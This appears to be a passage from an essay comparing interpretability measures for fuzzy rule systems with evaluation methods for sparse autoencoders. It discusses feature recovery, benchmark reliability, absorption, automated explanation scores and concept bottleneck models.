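Both scores detect gaps, but they are averages, and coverage must hold for every value. An autoencoder can therefore score well while missing almost all the rare features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They built each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by combining an average of 20 out of 3,200 random directions, and gave each of four types of autoencoder a dictionary with one entry per direction.

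When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. But three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. They found almost only the most frequent features. When all features were equally common, one type recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Another recovered just 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about two thirds of the variance.

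The designer of a fuzzy system would notice a gap like this because some temperatures would have no term. A measure closer to coverage would use the worst-reconstructed tokens rather than the average. Even this might not be enough, because a dictionary can represent an activation accurately with the wrong features, just as a mixture of LOW and HIGH might stand in for a missing MEDIUM.

### Whether good reconstruction predicts usefulness

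Karvonen and colleagues compared reconstruction and sparsity with performance on tasks that people might want to use the features for. In one test, a single feature has to predict a labelled concept, such as whether a review is positive. In another, changing some features should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer that people in Paris speak French. Two more tests check whether removing features affects only the intended concept. For instance, removing features connected with gender should stop a classifier from using gender to guess someone's profession.

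Good reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably predict success in these tests. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features at the same time, reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other types. Yet they were the best type at separating concepts, and at the usual levels of sparsity they did best on five of the eight measures. Simpler methods without autoencoders beat every type of autoencoder on several tasks.

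The measures also need checking. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of the measures in SAEBench by repeating them with different random seeds, tracking them during training, and comparing some of them with the known truth on artificial data. The two measures that remove features did badly. When they removed 500 features, their scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. On artificial data, the measure based on removing an unwanted association ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones.

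This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka autoencoders, because two of their five wins came from these tests. It doesn't make reconstruction a good measure of usefulness, because Korznikov and colleagues' experiments with artificial data showed the same problem in a different way.

The measure that predicts a concept from a few features performed better. On artificial data, its scores were mostly higher when the dictionary matched the true features more closely. The most reliable version used 113 datasets, while the original used five. However, on the simplest artificial tasks, almost every autoencoder scored above 0.99, even though some matched the true features much better than others.

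Chanin also trained four similar variants of one type, three times each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants with any confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Researchers can therefore measure reconstruction much more precisely than usefulness, even though reconstruction doesn't predict usefulness very well.

Fuzzy indices would easily pass some of Chanin's tests. Total rule length has no random noise, since a program gets the same number every time it counts. But as he points out, an arbitrary function of the features could also be repeatable. Comparing a measure with a known truth is more informative. Fuzzy researchers could do something similar by generating data from a known rule base and checking which indices score it better than other rule bases that fit the data equally well.

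Karvonen and colleagues consider it meaningless to merge their measures into one number, because the weights would be arbitrary and users' needs differ. Many researchers who study fuzzy systems have reached the same conclusion about combined scores.

### Splitting and absorption

A dictionary can lose distinguishability through feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. A feature for punctuation might become separate features for commas, full stops and brackets. Splitting can be useful, but too much of it produces several features that people would describe in the same words.

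David Chanin and co-workers described absorption in 2024, and Karvonen and colleagues explain how it follows from the sparsity penalty. Every pig is a mammal, so a dictionary with separate features for pigs and mammals needs both to be active whenever a text mentions a pig. The autoencoder can activate just one if it learns "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead. The second feature looks like an ordinary mammal feature in most texts, but it stays inactive for pigs, for no reason that a reader could guess. Similarly, a feature for words that start with S might miss an arbitrary 5 per cent of them.

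The usual fuzzy measures of distinguishability would give a better score when absorption turns "mammal" into "mammal except pig". "Pig" and "mammal" overlap completely wherever "pig" applies, so their possibility is 1, the worst score. "Pig" and "mammal except pig" don't overlap, so their possibility is 0, the best score. The measures work for LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH because these words are alternatives on one scale, but not when one concept contains another, as the earlier example of the narrow term AROUND 20 inside MEDIUM suggested.

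Karvonen and colleagues therefore use a different test, based on a concept with a known answer, the first letter of a word. They measure absorption by looking for words on which the main feature for a letter fails and other features make up for it. They extend the original method to all layers of a model and to cases in which a feature fails only partly. Absorption got worse with dictionary size for every type of autoencoder, although only slightly for the Matryoshka type, so larger dictionaries had less dependable features despite their better explanation scores.

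The test needs labelled examples, so it covers only a tiny part of a dictionary. Spelling may not be a typical case either, because it is much clearer which words begin with S than which sentences are sarcastic. When people disagree about a concept's boundaries, there is no obvious way to count its exceptions.

### Scoring written explanations

Cointension, the agreement between what a word means to a reader and what the system uses it for, has the most widely used counterpart. Steven Bills and co-workers at OpenAI introduced the original method for individual units of a language model in 2023. As Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe it, the method has three steps:

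1. Show a language model some texts and how active the unit was on each token, and ask for an explanation.
2. Ask a language model to predict the unit's activity on texts from the explanation alone.
3. Compare the predicted activity with the real activity, using their correlation.

This took a lot of computation, so later researchers replaced the second step with a classification task. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, a model is given the explanation and 100 passages, half of which activate the feature, and has to identify which ones do. The score is the share of correct answers. As in Friedman and colleagues' test, the even split means a high score doesn't guarantee good results on ordinary text.

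The method keeps the central idea of cointension, that a reader who knows the word should be able to tell where it applies. It would also work for the ventilator, where someone could tell a caretaker that a set means "medium temperature" and ask her to guess the membership of various temperatures. But in the automated version, language models both write and read the phrase, so the score measures how well a feature matches a language model's understanding of it, which might differ from a person's.

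Silva and colleagues describe an older test that did use people. Participants saw five words that belonged together according to a model, plus one intruder, such as "quickly" in a list of parts of a house. If they could find the intruder, the group had a recognisable meaning. In a comparison of three methods for finding topics in documents, the one that predicted new documents best was the least interpretable on such tests, so an automatic score was again a misleading guide to interpretability.

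Heap and colleagues tested whether explanation scores can distinguish a language model that has learned something from one that hasn't. They used trained and randomly weighted versions of Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of each version, drew 100 features from each autoencoder, and had a large language model explain the features and predict where they were active.

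The scores of the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, and the gap was wider for small models. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token given to the trained model with fresh random numbers, so the same word was represented differently every time. Explanation scores then fell almost to chance.

Part of the explanation is that a random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find features for individual words. "The word *dog*" is then an accurate explanation of a feature, even though the network has learned nothing about dogs. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, while those in the random models mostly responded to only one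 or a few.

A high explanation score can therefore show that a feature is described correctly without showing that the feature affects the model's output. Cointension for single fuzzy sets has the same limit. The ventilator's fuzzy set HIGH may match a caretaker's idea of a high temperature exactly, but this doesn't tell her what the ventilator does when the temperature is high.

Korznikov and colleagues used a real, trained model but restricted the autoencoder. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Explanations of these features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. This result is less damning than it sounds because the features were only partly random. The limit allows an angle of up to 37 degrees, at which a direction can still have a component of 0.6 towards something learned in training.

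Versions with completely fixed random parts did clearly worse on some measures. One reached an explained variance of 0.58, against 0.85 for normal training. Fixing the random numbers that determine where features are active left only about 30 per cent of the features with explanation scores above 0.7. The experiments show that a score of 0.9 is weak evidence of a well-learned dictionary, but they don't show that learning makes no difference. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the evaluation methods rather than of sparse autoencoders.

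Chanin could not check explanation scores against a known truth, because artificial features have no meaning to explain. But he found the scores repeatable, since the average varied by about 0.004 between runs on the same autoencoder.

Both Heap's and Korznikov's groups recommend comparing every score with a random baseline. Most structural measures of fuzzy systems would fail this test. Nauck's index, for example, would still be 0.1875 if someone swapped the ventilator's settings so that it ran at full power in cold rooms and switched off in hot ones.

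### Choosing the words first

The biggest difference between the two fields is the order of work. A fuzzy designer decides that temperature matters and that HIGH is one of its terms before writing any rules, whereas researchers studying a neural network have to find and name its features after training.

Some fuzzy measures make little sense without words chosen in advance. GM3M, for example, compares tuned sets with the sets a user originally accepted, but a network's features have no original version that a user accepted. Measures of order and even spacing require terms on a common scale, and the features in a dictionary don't share one. No one can check whether a dictionary is complete, because there is no list of the concepts it should contain.

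The features also depend on chance. Chanin cites a study by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose in which autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds had only about 30 per cent of their features in common. This overlap would score about 0.3 on Margot and Luta's stability measure for rules. A feature named in one dictionary may therefore be missing from another.

Choosing the words first also has drawbacks. *Concept frustration* (2026) divides the concepts behind a task into known and unknown ones, and notes that a model limited to the known concepts may be less accurate when the task depends heavily on the unknown ones. If the caretaker also turned the ventilator up whenever someone was smoking, no set of rules about temperature and humidity could reproduce her decisions. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) adds that concepts chosen independently of the data may miss important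 variation or be difficult for an image network to recognise.

De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, combine the two orders. The researchers, from Politecnico di Milano and MIT, start from an image classifier and turn it into a concept bottleneck model, which has to recognise named concepts first and choose a class from those. For a skin lesion, these might include "uneven pigment". The method works as follows:

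1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's activations.
2. Show a language model ten images that strongly activate a feature and ten that don't, and ask for a short name. It may not use the names of the classes.
3. Merge names that mean nearly the same thing, and have the language model mark each concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images.
4. Train a new layer to predict these labels, then a simple classifier that uses only the layer's output.

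De Santis and colleagues train a new detector to fit a feature's name instead of using the original feature directly, because they regard the name as only a hypothesis about what the feature does. The word then comes first, as in a fuzzy system. The remaining difference is that a language model determines which images the word applies to, and the people who will use the classifier may disagree with the result.

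### Fuzzy measures as design limits

Limits on a model's size become meaningful again once the model has named concepts. A concept bottleneck model can encode extra information in the exact strengths of its concepts, a problem known as leakage. De Santis and colleagues cite research in which replacing the concepts with random words gave similar accuracy. Having many concepts makes leakage easier and can also make short explanations misleading. If the strongest concept adds 3 to the score of a class and 100 others add 0.1 each, an explanation that mentions only the strongest omits a combined contribution of 10.

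The researchers allowed each prediction to use at most five concepts, according to the Vietnamese news site VietNamNet, which draws on a report by MIT News. This is much like limiting the number of fuzzy rules that may fire at once. De Santis and colleagues report that their models consistently beat earlier concept bottleneck models when all the models used the same small number of concepts. VietNamNet adds that black-box models can still be more accurate in some cases.

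The limit on length applies to each decision separately, so the model as a whole may use many more concepts. That suits a doctor who reads one explanation at a time, but it helps less with checking the whole classifier. A short explanation can also consist of badly named concepts, as the experiment with random words suggests. The limit works best together with a semantic check, such as asking people whether the concepts are present in a sample of images. A designer could also borrow the idea behind GM3M by having users approve the labels for a few images and rejecting any later version of the detector whose labels differ too much from the approved ones.

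Weight-sparse models use a similar limit at a lower level, on the number of connections. Gao and colleagues estimate that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and they don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. They hope to build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, from 2020, and to study larger models indirectly. In a first attempt, they trained a sparse model to match an already trained ordinary one, along with a way to translate between the two models' activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark then changed which mark the ordinary model produced.

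They also regard circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability, so they spent about a day on each of three circuits working out what it did. One circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text and compares the result with a threshold. If this account is right, the model should make mistakes on long lists. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens.

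The model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers predicted this failure before they had seen it, which is much better evidence of understanding than the small number of edges. Caretakers could take the same kind of test with the ventilator's rules. But Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits because they looked simple, and even in these models some concepts are spread over several nodes that also do other things.
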